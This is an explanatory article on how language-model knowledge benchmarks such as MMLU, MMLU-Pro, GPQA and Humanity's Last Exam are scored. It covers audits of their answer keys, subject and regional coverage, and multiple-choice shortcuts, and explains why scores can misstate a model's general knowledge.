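# Why Benchmark Scores Can Misstate a Language Model's General Knowledge

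## What knowledge tests ask and what a score is taken to mean

A language model is a program that predicts text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Researchers, companies and buyers compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. Each question, along with any answer options, is called an item. Several of the best-known benchmarks consist of exam questions in law, medicine, history, physics and dozens of other subjects. People often take a high score on one of them as proof that the model has broad knowledge.

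Developers encourage people to interpret benchmark scores broadly. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model the most intelligent in the world and cites scores of 98% on a benchmark of very hard mathematics and 99.9% on a set of puzzle games. Each score measures performance on a particular set of problems, so using it to support a claim about the model as a whole requires assuming that it reflects the model's ability more generally.

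### From web text to a percentage

A developer starts with an enormous collection of text, including web pages, books and all of Wikipedia. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that did come next, then adjusts the numbers slightly to make that token more probable. After a very large number of adjustments, the model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because such sentences tend to continue that way.

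Developers first train a language model to continue text, a stage they call pretraining. They then train it further to follow instructions, and many recent models also write out long passages of reasoning before they answer. A model's knowledge exists as a tendency to continue text in one way rather than another, not as facts someone typed into a table, and people usually find out what it knows by asking it questions.

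Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, described a procedure for turning an exam question into a point. Their benchmark, MMLU, gives each item four options, A to D. The prompt, meaning the text that the model receives, opens with a line announcing multiple-choice questions about some subject. Up to five worked examples follow, each with its answer, and they are there mainly to show the model the format. Then comes the item itself, and the prompt stops after the word "Answer:". The model assigns probabilities to the next token as it always does. The scorer looks only at the probabilities of the four letters and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer. If the letter matches the answer key, which is the list of answers that the benchmark counts as correct, the item earns one point, and otherwise it earns nothing. The score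 is the average:

score = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n, where each x is 1 or 0 and n is the number of items.

That average doesn't show how confident the model was in each answer. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a question about the number of chromosomes in human somatic cells. The correct answer is 46, but GPT-3, the OpenAI model they were testing, chose 23, the number of pairs, with 97.5% confidence. It scored zero on the question, just as it would have if it had spread its probability almost evenly over the four options and slightly favored a wrong one. Similarly, a model that puts 26% on the right option and a little less on each of the others gets the full point.

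Guessing also sets a floor of about 25%, the score of a model that picks letters at random. If a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, and k is the share of items it knows, its score s equals k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (s − 0.25)/0.75. A score of 90% then corresponds to 86.7% known, and GPT-3's 43.9% to about 25%. The assumption is too simple, since a model that can rule out two options has an even chance of guessing correctly, but it shows that scores overstate knowledge more at the low end of the scale.

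Later benchmarks mostly take the answer from text that the model writes. In *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) had each model reason step by step, then searched its output for "answer is" followed by a letter. If that search failed, they tried another pattern, and if that also failed, they picked an option at random, which gave even an unreadable answer roughly a one-in-ten chance of a point. Most questions in the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam have no options. Its makers, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors, explain the scoring in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). A second language model compares the final answer with the key and accepts equivalent forms, such as a decimal in place of a fraction. The percentages that these procedures produce are not on the same scale.

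### Tests that became too easy

The early question-answering benchmarks were tests of reading. In SQuAD, which Stanford researchers released in 2016, the model receives a paragraph from Wikipedia and a question whose answer is a phrase in that paragraph. A model needs little knowledge of the world for this, since the answer is on the page. A second version added questions that the paragraph does not answer. By 2021 the best systems had long outscored the human annotators on it, as Bowman and Dahl (2021) noted in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*

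TriviaQA (2017) and Natural Questions (2019) came closer to testing general knowledge. Trivia enthusiasts wrote the questions in TriviaQA, and Natural Questions consists of queries that people typed into Google. Both came with documents to search for the answer, but researchers later withheld the documents and had models answer from memory. Real queries are appealing as test questions because nobody wrote them with a test in mind. However, Bowman and Dahl pointed out that people ask a product the questions they think it can handle, so the sample reflects users' idea of what a search engine is good for.

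MMLU followed in 2020. Models had reached human level on GLUE and then on SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tasks, within about a year of each release. In response, MMLU was designed to cover what people study. Students gathered 15,908 questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and the Graduate Record Examination, and sorted them into 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Five questions per subject serve as worked examples, about 1,500 more are for adjusting settings, and the rest form the test. AIMS's *MMLU*, a Stanford database of item-level results, lists 14,042 test questions, of which 13,937 are distinct.

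GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, and its smaller versions did no better than chance. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8%, a figure commentators still use as the threshold for calling a model expert. The researchers based that estimate on 95th-percentile scores from the exams behind the questions, and made what they call an educated guess where no such scores were available.

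Rein and Bowman (2023) designed *GPQA* to test depth of knowledge rather than breadth. Specialists wrote 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that were meant to be hard to answer even with a web search. People with or working towards a doctorate in the field got 65% right, while skilled people from other fields got 34%, despite spending more than half an hour per question with full web access. Developers usually report scores on a subset, GPQA Diamond. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), it contains the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

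MMLU had become saturated, meaning that the leading models scored so high that the test could no longer distinguish them. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in March 2023. More than a year later, Wang and colleagues reported that the strongest models still scored 86% to 87%, with GPT-4o at 87.4%. To build MMLU-Pro, they ran eight small models on MMLU and removed the 5,886 questions that more than four of them answered correctly. They then added harder problems from college-level sources, for a total of 12,032 questions, and raised the number of options from four to as many as ten. GPT-4o scored 72.6% on MMLU-Pro, nine points ahead of GPT-4-Turbo, compared with a one-point lead on MMLU.

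Wang and colleagues' MMLU-Pro is better than MMLU for ranking models, but a low score on it is weaker evidence that a model lacks facts. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's score on MMLU-Pro by 19%, whereas it slightly lowered models' scores on MMLU. When Wang and colleagues examined 120 of GPT-4o's wrong answers on MMLU-Pro, they attributed 39% to faulty reasoning, 35% to a lack of knowledge of the field, and 12% to miscalculation.

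Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) went furthest in seeking difficult questions. Its organisers offered $500,000 in prizes and drew questions from nearly 1,000 contributors in 50 countries. One question asks how many paired tendons a certain small bone in a hummingbird supports. Contributors had to try each question on leading models first. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions that the models got wrong. These went on to human reviewers, and 2,500 ended up in the public set, 41% of them in mathematics. When HLE was released, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 8.0%.

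The HLE consortium says that the low scores were partly by design. The organisers removed questions that models could already answer, so an HLE score measures progress on what models of late 2024 could not do and does not estimate the share of expert knowledge a model has. Bowman and Dahl had objected to this way of building tests years earlier, because it can remove whole areas that a task requires and that current models have mastered.

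### Scores in late 2026

| Benchmark | Items | Format | Early result | Recent leading result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (2020) | 14,042 | four options | 43.9% (GPT-3) | above 90% |
| GPQA Diamond (2023) | 198 | four options | 39% (GPT-4) | saturated |
| MMLU-Pro (2024) | 12,032 | up to ten options | 72.6% (GPT-4o) | about 91% |
| HLE (2025) | 2,500 | mostly short answers | 8.0% (o1) | 55.5% (Claude Fable 5) |
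| HLE-Diamond (2026) | 1,000 | subset of HLE | | 80.2% (Claude Fable 5.2) |

The multiple-choice tests are no longer useful for ranking the best models. The HLE consortium reports that leading models score above 90% on MMLU. Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam*, an undated page on a benchmark-tracking site, gives a figure of about 91% for MMLU-Pro, which is only a rough guide. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, dropped GPQA Diamond from its main index in September 2026 because models had saturated it. Its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, now lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and even the full HLE as legacy tests. Scale Labs, the research arm of one of the two organisations behind HLE, also considers that doing well on MMLU and GPQA no longer signals much progress.

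HLE has moved quickly. GPT-5 scored 25.3% in the consortium's own results. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* has Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 54.9%, and both of those models have since had successors. In September 2026 the makers of HLE issued a refined subset of 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scores 80.2%, GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2% and Gemini 4 Neon 71.3%. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max scores 44.9%. These gaps are wide enough that the subset still ranks models. (Nobody should read the step from 55.5% to 80.2% as one model's improvement over another, since the questions differ.)

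Saturation makes a test less useful for ranking models, but it is not evidence against the models themselves. No program in 2020 could answer nine in ten questions across 57 school and professional subjects. When a model does so now, the natural explanation is that it knows a lot, provided the questions are sound and it did not simply memorise them.

### What the score is supposed to measure

A language model's general knowledge is the range of facts it can state correctly across subjects, however it is asked. Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia can pick it out of four cities, name it without being given options, reject the claim that Sydney is the capital, and say which country has Canberra as its capital. In people these abilities usually occur together, so an examiner can test one and assume the rest, but a model may have one without the others.

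Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. A bathroom scale that gives the same reading every morning is reliable, but it has little construct validity as a test of health.

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that to reach high accuracy on MMLU, models "must possess extensive world knowledge and problem solving ability", which rules out any other route to a high score. They reasoned that earlier benchmarks came with large training sets full of accidental clues, which a model could learn to exploit. MMLU came with no such training set, so a model would have to rely on what it had learned from general reading, much as a person does. They also expected the test to remain "an enduring and informative goalpost", which it did for about three years.

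Other results in the same paper make the inference look less secure. GPT-3 scored 47.4% on college medicine and 29.9% on elementary mathematics, which would be a very odd profile for a human student. Exams for people can be short because teachers know what else a person who passes can probably do, but that knowledge did not carry over to GPT-3. Hendrycks and colleagues recognized this and recommended using the test to find a model's blind spots, which requires no claim about general ability. The HLE consortium later limited its claims too, writing that high accuracy would show expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers but would not by itself suggest that a model can do research.

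*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) takes its title from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything. The museum has a room for carrots and a room for things that can tickle you, and its last door, labeled "Everything Else", leads outside. Raji and colleagues argued that calling a benchmark "general" makes the same mistake, because any dataset is finite and somebody chose its contents for some purpose in some setting. They argued that testing a general ability would require choosing tasks systematically, from a theory of that ability, but found that benchmark makers had used samples of convenience.

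Their case studies were GLUE and ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, but the description also fits MMLU well. Its questions are the ones that students could find free online. Its makers note that it has 57 subjects, the same as the number of Atari games in a well-known benchmark for game-playing programs. Subjects that fit none of the main headings, including medicine, marketing and world poverty statistics, are grouped under "Other".

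Bowman and Dahl were more hopeful, and thought the remedy was better benchmarks. They agreed that systems with excellent scores failed on simple cases, and admitted that no simple test can establish whether a benchmark is valid. In their view, a good benchmark should cover the full range of language that the task involves, include a plausible test of each behaviour it is meant to measure, and contain too few accidental clues for a system to come near human scores without those behaviours. They concluded that if a benchmark is valid, a clear gain on it should reappear on any other reasonable test of the same task.

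The two papers differ in whether the ability they discuss has clear limits. Bowman and Dahl had in mind a well-specified task in one variety of language and one subject area, for which a representative sample of questions makes sense. Raji and colleagues were attacking claims about ability in general, which has no defined set of questions to sample from. General knowledge falls somewhere in between. Facts can at least be listed, as in an encyclopedia, and a test-maker could draw a random sample from the list and say precisely what population the score describes. That population would include only facts the encyclopedia's editors thought worth recording, but this limitation would be known. MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and HLE were not built this way.

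### From the test items to knowledge in use

Suppose a model scores 90% on MMLU and a hospital or a newspaper concludes that it would make a well-informed assistant. This conclusion assumes that the model would do as well on other questions of the same kind, that doing well on such questions shows it knows the subject, and that its knowledge of the subject would be useful in practice. Any of these assumptions could be wrong, and each needs different evidence to test it.

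The 90% may be slightly wrong if the answer key contains errors. Experts can check for errors by reviewing each question.

Generalizing from these items to all such items first requires allowing for chance, since a model may have been given unusually easy questions. For a score p on n items, the standard error, which is the typical size of the deviation due to chance in the choice of items, is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 90% on MMLU's 14,042 items, this is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 14,042), or about 0.0025, which is a quarter of a percentage point. Another random draw of the same size would nearly always give a score between 89.5% and 90.5%. The hundred or so duplicate questions in MMLU make no visible difference to this result. Small samples are therefore not the main problem with the overall score. They matter more for individual MMLU subjects and smaller tests. At 90%, the standard error is three points for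 a subject with the minimum of 100 items, and about two points for the 198 items of GPQA Diamond. Sample size also matters when comparing strong models with similar scores. Bowman and Dahl estimated that detecting a rise from 98% to 98.1% takes two orders of magnitude more items than detecting one from 80% to 81%, though the formula above gives a factor of about twelve.

The standard error formula assumes that the items were drawn at random from the pool they are supposed to represent, and that the model has not been trained on them. For MMLU, students instead collected the questions they could find. Those questions have been on the web ever since, so they or close equivalents may have entered a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. A standard error of a quarter of a point does not account for either problem, because both push the score in one direction instead of scattering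 it. To study these problems, researchers reword the items or shuffle the options, search training data for the questions, deliberately train models on test questions to see how far the score rises, and write new questions to match the old ones.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 elementary prompts in families of four close variants. Each family is built around one simple task, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but succeeded consistently across a family only 85.8% of the time on average. Some of that drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time on each of four unrelated questions gets all four right about 89% of the time. Most of the errors were also failures of vision, not knowledge. Still, the finding matters for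 interpreting individual answers. Even when a high average carries over quite well to new questions of the same kind, a right answer to one question can be weaker evidence than one would think that the model will get a close variant right.

Inferring knowledge of a subject from answers to exam items raises different doubts. Multiple-choice questions show the model the right answer, and recognising an answer is easier than producing one. Exam writers also favour what textbooks cover, so the tests rarely include facts that appear in only a few documents. Experiments that hide the question or remove the options show how much the format helps, and recall tests such as SimpleQA show how much a model knows when it must supply a short fact itself. But if statistics over many models show that those that do well on one test reliably do well on quite different ones, then a score is evidence of more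 than the ability to answer that test's items, and the case for the benchmarks is much stronger.

How well a model uses its knowledge is the hardest thing to test, because testing it takes people or real work. A model may have the relevant fact but fail to mention it when someone describes a problem badly, or may mention it among several wrong suggestions. Trials in which people use a model to answer their own questions test this directly. Work tasks test it less precisely. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the daily business of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two that top the institute's own capabilities index. Such tasks also require judgement and persistence, so the failures do not prove that the models lacked knowledge, but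 they do show that a top capabilities ranking did not ensure work of the standard Epoch expects.

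## Audits of the questions and answer keys

The simplest way to check a benchmark is to read it. Some researchers have read the papers in which benchmark makers explain what their tests measure, and others have gone through the questions and checked the answers.

### How benchmark makers justify their tests

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review the papers behind 445 language-model benchmarks. The researchers started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. A small OpenAI model then screened out papers that did not test what language models can do or did not introduce a benchmark. The experts read the remaining 522 and kept 445.

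For each paper, a reviewer answered 21 questions about the ability the benchmark's makers wanted to measure, the task they chose, how they scored it and what they concluded. GSM8K, for example, uses school mathematics word problems to test multi-step mathematical reasoning, and counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches the key.

Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the ability their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measures that ability. About a third compared the benchmark with others that measure something similar, and 16.0% used error estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

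These figures describe what the makers wrote, and a test can be valid even if nobody argued that it was. The coding is also somewhat rough. Two reviewers who read the same 46 papers had an agreement score of 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many of the benchmarks also test reasoning or programming, not knowledge. Still, almost half of the benchmarks came without an argument that the score measures the ability, so anyone who uses the score that way has to supply one.

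Sampling was another weak point. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks chose any of their items at random from a defined set, and 38.2% used human exams or other existing sources. Bean and colleagues point out that exam writers make choices that suit people. An exam that bans calculators, for example, uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it does not predict how the model will handle larger numbers.

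### Errors in MMLU

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, randomly selected 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, and 14 experts reviewed all 5,700. The experts checked whether each question and its options were clear, how many options were correct, and whether the correct one matched the answer key. When they could find the original source online, they also checked the answer given there. The labelled set is called MMLU-Redux.

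Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions are faulty. With 100 questions per subject, the standard error of that figure is about half a percentage point. Virology was by far the worst subject, with 57 faulty questions out of 100, 33 of which had a wrong key. Many of those 33 were easy, so the researchers suspect that the mistakes arose when someone extracted the questions from a textbook's materials. Logical fallacies had 26 faulty questions and college chemistry 25. Some chemistry questions ran over several lines in the original, and in MMLU part of the question became option A and option D was lost. In one formal logic question, the key marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as right and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as wrong, although the two formulas are equivalent. An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that appears nowhere. The experts found no faulty questions in nine subjects, including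 philosophy and college physics.

Professional law has 1,534 questions, and 18% of those sampled were faulty. At that rate, about 276 law questions are faulty, or roughly 30% of all the faulty questions in MMLU. Virology gets most of the attention, but it has only 166 questions, about 95 of them faulty.

### The highest score that knowledge can earn

A model that knew every fact MMLU asks about would score 93.5% if it lost the point on every faulty question, but it would still earn the point on some of them. When two options are both correct, it would have about an even chance of picking the one in the key. When no option is correct, it would have to guess and would match the key about a quarter of the time. It might also earn the point on a clumsily worded question if the meaning is still clear enough to work out, but it would have to guess if essential information were missing.

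| Fault | Share of MMLU | Expected loss for an all-knowing model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | 1.42% | 1.42 points |
| No correct option | 0.62% | 0.47 points |
| Several correct options | 1.54% | 0.77 points |
| Unclear question or options | 2.91% | 0 to 2.18 points |
| All faults | 6.49% | 2.66 to 4.84 points |

The shares come from Gema and colleagues, and the losses follow from the assumptions about guessing. Under these assumptions, a model with perfect knowledge would score between 95.2% and 97.3%. A model that scores 92% therefore has three to five points left to gain through knowledge, not eight. A model that scores above about 98.6% must be matching some wrong keys, however lucky it is on other questions. It may have seen the test, or learned the same mistake from the source used by whoever wrote the key.

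Faulty items can also put two models in the wrong order well below the ceiling. If f is the share of faulty items, a is a model's accuracy on sound items and m is how often it matches the key on faulty ones, then

score = (1 − f) × a + f × m.

If 6.5% of a benchmark's items have faulty answer keys, a model with 92% accuracy on the sound items that matches half of the faulty keys scores 89.3%. A model with 91% accuracy on the sound items that matches 80% of the faulty keys scores 90.3%, so it ranks higher despite being less accurate on the sound items. This reversal requires the two models to differ a great deal on the faulty items, so a small share of faulty keys usually leaves large gaps between models intact.

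Gema and colleagues found hints that some models do match faulty keys. In professional law and formal logic, models did about as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, or better, which the researchers read as possible evidence of memorisation. At least part of this may have another explanation, because most of the faulty questions in both subjects have more than one correct option (11 of 18 in law and 9 of 13 in logic), and a model can match the key on such a question without having seen it before.

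### Disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Specialists wrote the questions for Humanity's Last Exam, but the way the organisers selected them can concentrate errors in the answer key. They kept questions that leading models got wrong, and a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the key is mistaken. If, as an illustration, 3% of the 70,000 attempts had involved a wrong key, and all of those had counted as stumping the models, wrong keys would have made up about 16% of the 13,000 questions that went on to human reviewers.

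The reviewers were not well placed to remove errors. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the organisers expected them only to check that each question followed the guidelines, not to verify each solution in full. After the release, the organisers paid people to report errors.

In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI to check the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Judging by published literature, it concluded that about 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

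The exam's makers agreed there was a problem but disputed its size. They had some of the biology, chemistry and health questions reviewed again and put the rate of expert disagreement at about 18%. Counting a question as bad if even one reviewer objected raised the figure to 25%, close to FutureHouse's. In several cases, one reviewer knew of something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper, that settled the answer. For the whole public set, the makers estimated a rate of 15.4% after two rounds of review, in each of which students from leading US universities solved 200 questions.

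Part of the dispute is about what counts as an error. Some questions draw on contributors' own laboratory work, and the makers argue that a literature search cannot refute the answers. They have a point, but this also makes the answers hard for anyone else to confirm. Other questions ask for the most plausible of the given options, while some outside reviewers looked for an answer that would be right without any options. Even by the makers' own figure, a model that always agreed with the dissenting expert would score about 85%.

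Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, tried to correct the whole exam. The team works at Alibaba, which also develops the Qwen models. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the decision. They passed 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged. Two separate teams of experts proposed corrections to the questions that looked repairable, which produced 1,143 revised items. The other 689 remain uncertain because the experts disagreed or lacked the specialist knowledge to decide.

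More than 668 questions had correct answers, because many of the revisions concern the written explanation that comes with an answer. The explanation isn't used in scoring, so those errors don't affect a model's score. Other errors do affect it. For example, one answer key gave a network called the reticular formation as the site of the damage that causes complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which moves the eye. The correct answer is the midbrain, where the nerve begins.

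### Questions that break the rules of exam writing

A question can have a correct key and still be a bad question. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to check 12 multiple-choice benchmarks for three flaws: questions that already appear on the web, options that give the answer away without the question (which researchers examine with choices-only tests), and bad writing. It grades the writing against 19 rules from educators, who have studied bad questions for decades. Among other things, the rules require one correct answer, plausible wrong options, and options that fit the question grammatically. In one item, the question refers to "this item" but one option is the plural "used styrofoam plates", which gives test-takers a grammatical reason to reject it.

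A question is unacceptable by the educators' standard if it breaks two or more rules. The program flagged 25% of a set of SAT mathematics questions as unacceptable and 64% of MMLU. It also flagged 97% of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and every sampled question in HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible ending to a passage. In general, questions from student exams broke far fewer rules than questions written by crowd workers or language models. Exam questions were also easier to find online because people post them as study aids; 45% of the MMLU sample was found there.

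These rates are less reliable than the counts from MMLU-Redux. On writing flaws, the program's best judge agreed with human annotators 81.5% of the time, but a judge that never found any flaw would have agreed 74.4% of the time. The program also seems strict, since it flagged about 10% of MMLU questions for having options marked wrong that are in fact correct, while Gema's experts found multiple correct answers in 1.5%. The rates are probably more reliable for comparing benchmarks than as absolute percentages.

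Models scored lower on badly written questions. Averaged over the benchmarks, ten models correctly answered 75% of the questions with two or more flaws and 84% of the rest. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 83%. This does not prove that the writing caused the difference, because badly written questions may also cover harder material. Testing whether it did would require rewriting the same questions and giving them to the models again. Some flaws, such as an implausible wrong option or a grammatical clue, make a question easier.

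Attempts to improve benchmarks have introduced new flaws. A language model wrote the additional wrong options in MMLU-Pro. Balepur and colleagues estimate that the share of questions with implausible wrong options rose from 7% in MMLU to 17% in MMLU-Pro, and the share with correct options marked as wrong rose from 10% to 22%. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The keyed answer is "zero", and one of the added wrong options is "does not change". A model that picks this option is correct but gets no credit, so part of the drop in scores from MMLU to MMLU-Pro comes from flawed options rather than harder questions.

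### Which subjects and places the questions cover

A benchmark free of errors could still cover an odd selection of facts. A subject's weight in the MMLU score depends on how many questions the students happened to find. Professional law makes up 11% of the test, while college chemistry, with 100 questions, makes up 0.7%. Law, a set of moral scenarios and a section called "Miscellaneous" together make up almost a quarter of the score. A model could improve noticeably on MMLU by learning only more law. In Humanity's Last Exam, the humanities and social sciences together make up only 9% of the questions.

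Gema and colleagues also note that the law and accounting questions assume US rules without saying so, and that a virology question refers to "the Latino population" as if the reader were in the United States. A lawyer in Nairobi could answer one of the law questions correctly under Kenyan law and still be marked wrong.

Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) measured this slant in *Global MMLU*, a version of the test in 42 languages. Annotators labelled a sample of MMLU's questions and found that 28% required knowledge tied to a particular culture or region. Of the questions that required geographic knowledge, 84.9% were about North America or Europe. Translating such questions does not help much, since a question about the US constitution still tests knowledge of the US when it is asked in Swahili. Model rankings changed more when the researchers used only the culturally specific questions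 than when they left those out. This is partly expected, because the remaining questions make up nearly three quarters of the test and so resemble the whole more closely.

This doesn't make the individual questions wrong, and a model that knows American law deserves the points. But a score of 90% on MMLU doesn't mean that a model knows 90% of what educated people around the world know, because the test covers very few of the facts that educated people in Lagos or Jakarta would consider basic.

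### What happens when researchers correct the scores

An audit can show that a question is faulty, but the fault's effect on the comparison between models depends on how each model answered the question. To measure that effect, researchers have to correct or remove the faulty questions and score the models again.

Gema and colleagues rescored models on only the sound questions in five of MMLU's worst subjects and reported large changes in rank. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B rose from eighth to first among ten models. They reported this as a rise from 16th, but that rank comes from a longer leaderboard. Only 43 sound virology questions remained, and the ten models' scores on them ran from 86% to 93%, a difference of three questions. Four models tied for first place. A change of rank on so few questions is very weak evidence of which model knows more virology.

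In another of their examples, GPT-4's score on human sexuality fell from 91% on all 131 questions to 43% on the 83 sound ones. It therefore missed about a dozen questions in the full set but 47 in the smaller one. Removing faulty questions can't add wrong answers, so the drop must be due to a technical fault. Perhaps the scoring program failed to read the model's answers in one of the two runs.

The rescoring of Humanity's Last Exam is much larger. Zhai and colleagues ran models five times on the original and corrected versions of the text-only questions.

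| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, corrected | Corrected items, before | Corrected items, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
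| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The corrected items are those whose question or answer the experts changed. They probably make up about a quarter of the exam, judging by how much scores rose on these items compared with the whole exam. The original exam understated every model's score by roughly 8 to 11.5 points, but the models' overall order stayed the same. Some gaps narrowed. DeepSeek V3.2 was 5.1 points behind Claude Opus 4.5 before the corrections and 2.4 points behind afterwards. On the corrected items alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

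The size of the rise is less certain than the stable order. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as evidence when deciding what to correct, and also used models to propose corrections. Experts made the final decisions, but if they sometimes deferred to a model's confident answer, the new key would favour answers that models tend to give. The 689 uncertain questions are also a problem because nobody knows how many points a perfect model should get on them.

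In Balepur and colleagues' audit of 12 benchmarks, removing questions found online, or questions whose options gave away the answer, did not change the ranking of ten models. Removing badly written questions moved some models by up to two places, more than removing the same number of questions at random did. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first, GPT-5 fell to second and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. The researchers say they chose the judge models that agreed best with people, which for writing flaws was Gemini 2.5 Pro itself. If a model tends not to flag questions it can answer easily, Gemini's own judgements would have helped it. Repeating the filtering with a judge from another company would show how much of the change in rank comes from the writing.

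## What multiple choice gives away

Someone who doesn't know the subject can still answer a multiple-choice question correctly, even if the question is clearly worded and its answer key is right. To measure how often this happens, researchers delete part of each question and show a model the rest. If the model does well without information it should need, its score on the full test may reflect something other than knowledge of the subject.

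The method comes from older tests of language understanding. In one common type of test, a program reads two sentences and says whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018 two groups, led by Suchin Gururangan and Adam Poliak, found that programs could often answer correctly from the second sentence alone, though the task is meant to require both. Crowd workers had written many of the sentences, and their habits left clues. Someone asked to contradict "A man is sleeping" may add "not", and a program can learn that "not" tends to mean contradiction. In the same year Kaushik and Lipton found that programs could answer many questions in reading tests without seeing the passage.

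Those programs had trained on thousands of examples from the same test, which gave them many chances to learn the test writers' habits. MMLU has no large training set, and its makers expected this to prevent models from scoring well that way.

### Options without a question

Language models can sometimes pick the right answer without seeing the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models only the options A to D, after a few worked examples in the same form. They used MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC (a set of school science questions). In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model clearly beat always choosing the letter that was most often correct. Meta's Llama 2 did best, scoring 58.5% on HellaSwag, where chance is 25%. People wrote HellaSwag's right endings and a program wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may have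 been enough to identify the right ones.

The researchers then tested whether the points came from models having seen the tests in training and memorised the correct letters. They showed each question with the correct answer printed four times, or with four blank options, so that only a model that remembered the letter could beat chance. The models almost never did, so exact memorisation is an unlikely explanation. However, this test would have missed a model that had learned the questions with their options in another order.

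Some options might also look right on their own. Balepur and colleagues showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was true. On MMLU and ARC, the models scored lower this way than when they saw all four options together, so they must have been comparing the options. For example, if three options are odd numbers and one is even, the even one stands out.

Finally, a model might guess the missing question from the options. When the researchers had each model write a question to fit the options and then answer it, accuracy on MMLU and ARC was about the same as with the options alone. They also read a sample of the questions Llama 2 wrote for ARC. In 43 cases, the model had written an answerable question and picked the right option. In 42% of those, its question meant the same as the original, though the wording always differed. When it picked a wrong option, its question never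 meant the same as the original.

Models that reason before answering can also beat chance without seeing the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) reports that all 12 models tested scored well above chance when given only the answer options, with GPT-5 reaching 55.7% on ARC. Writing out reasoning raised accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when models saw only the options, compared with at least 25 of 36 when they also saw the question.

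Some of the written reasoning relies on very shallow tricks. One hidden question asked which item would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. Gemini 2.5 Pro saw only the options, "car engine", "refrigerator", "frying pan" and "glass bottle", and chose the car engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. It answered correctly without using any chemistry. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle, which was wrong.

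### Whether guessing the question is cheating

In most of the reasoning that Balepur and colleagues read, the models used more legitimate strategies. They recalled facts about the options, rejected false statements, or worked out what the question probably was. When a model guessed the question and then picked the right option, its guess matched the original question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it picked a wrong option, the figures were 9% and 13%. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, but these texts passed several checks, including one in which another model predicted the chosen option from the reasoning more than 90% of the time.

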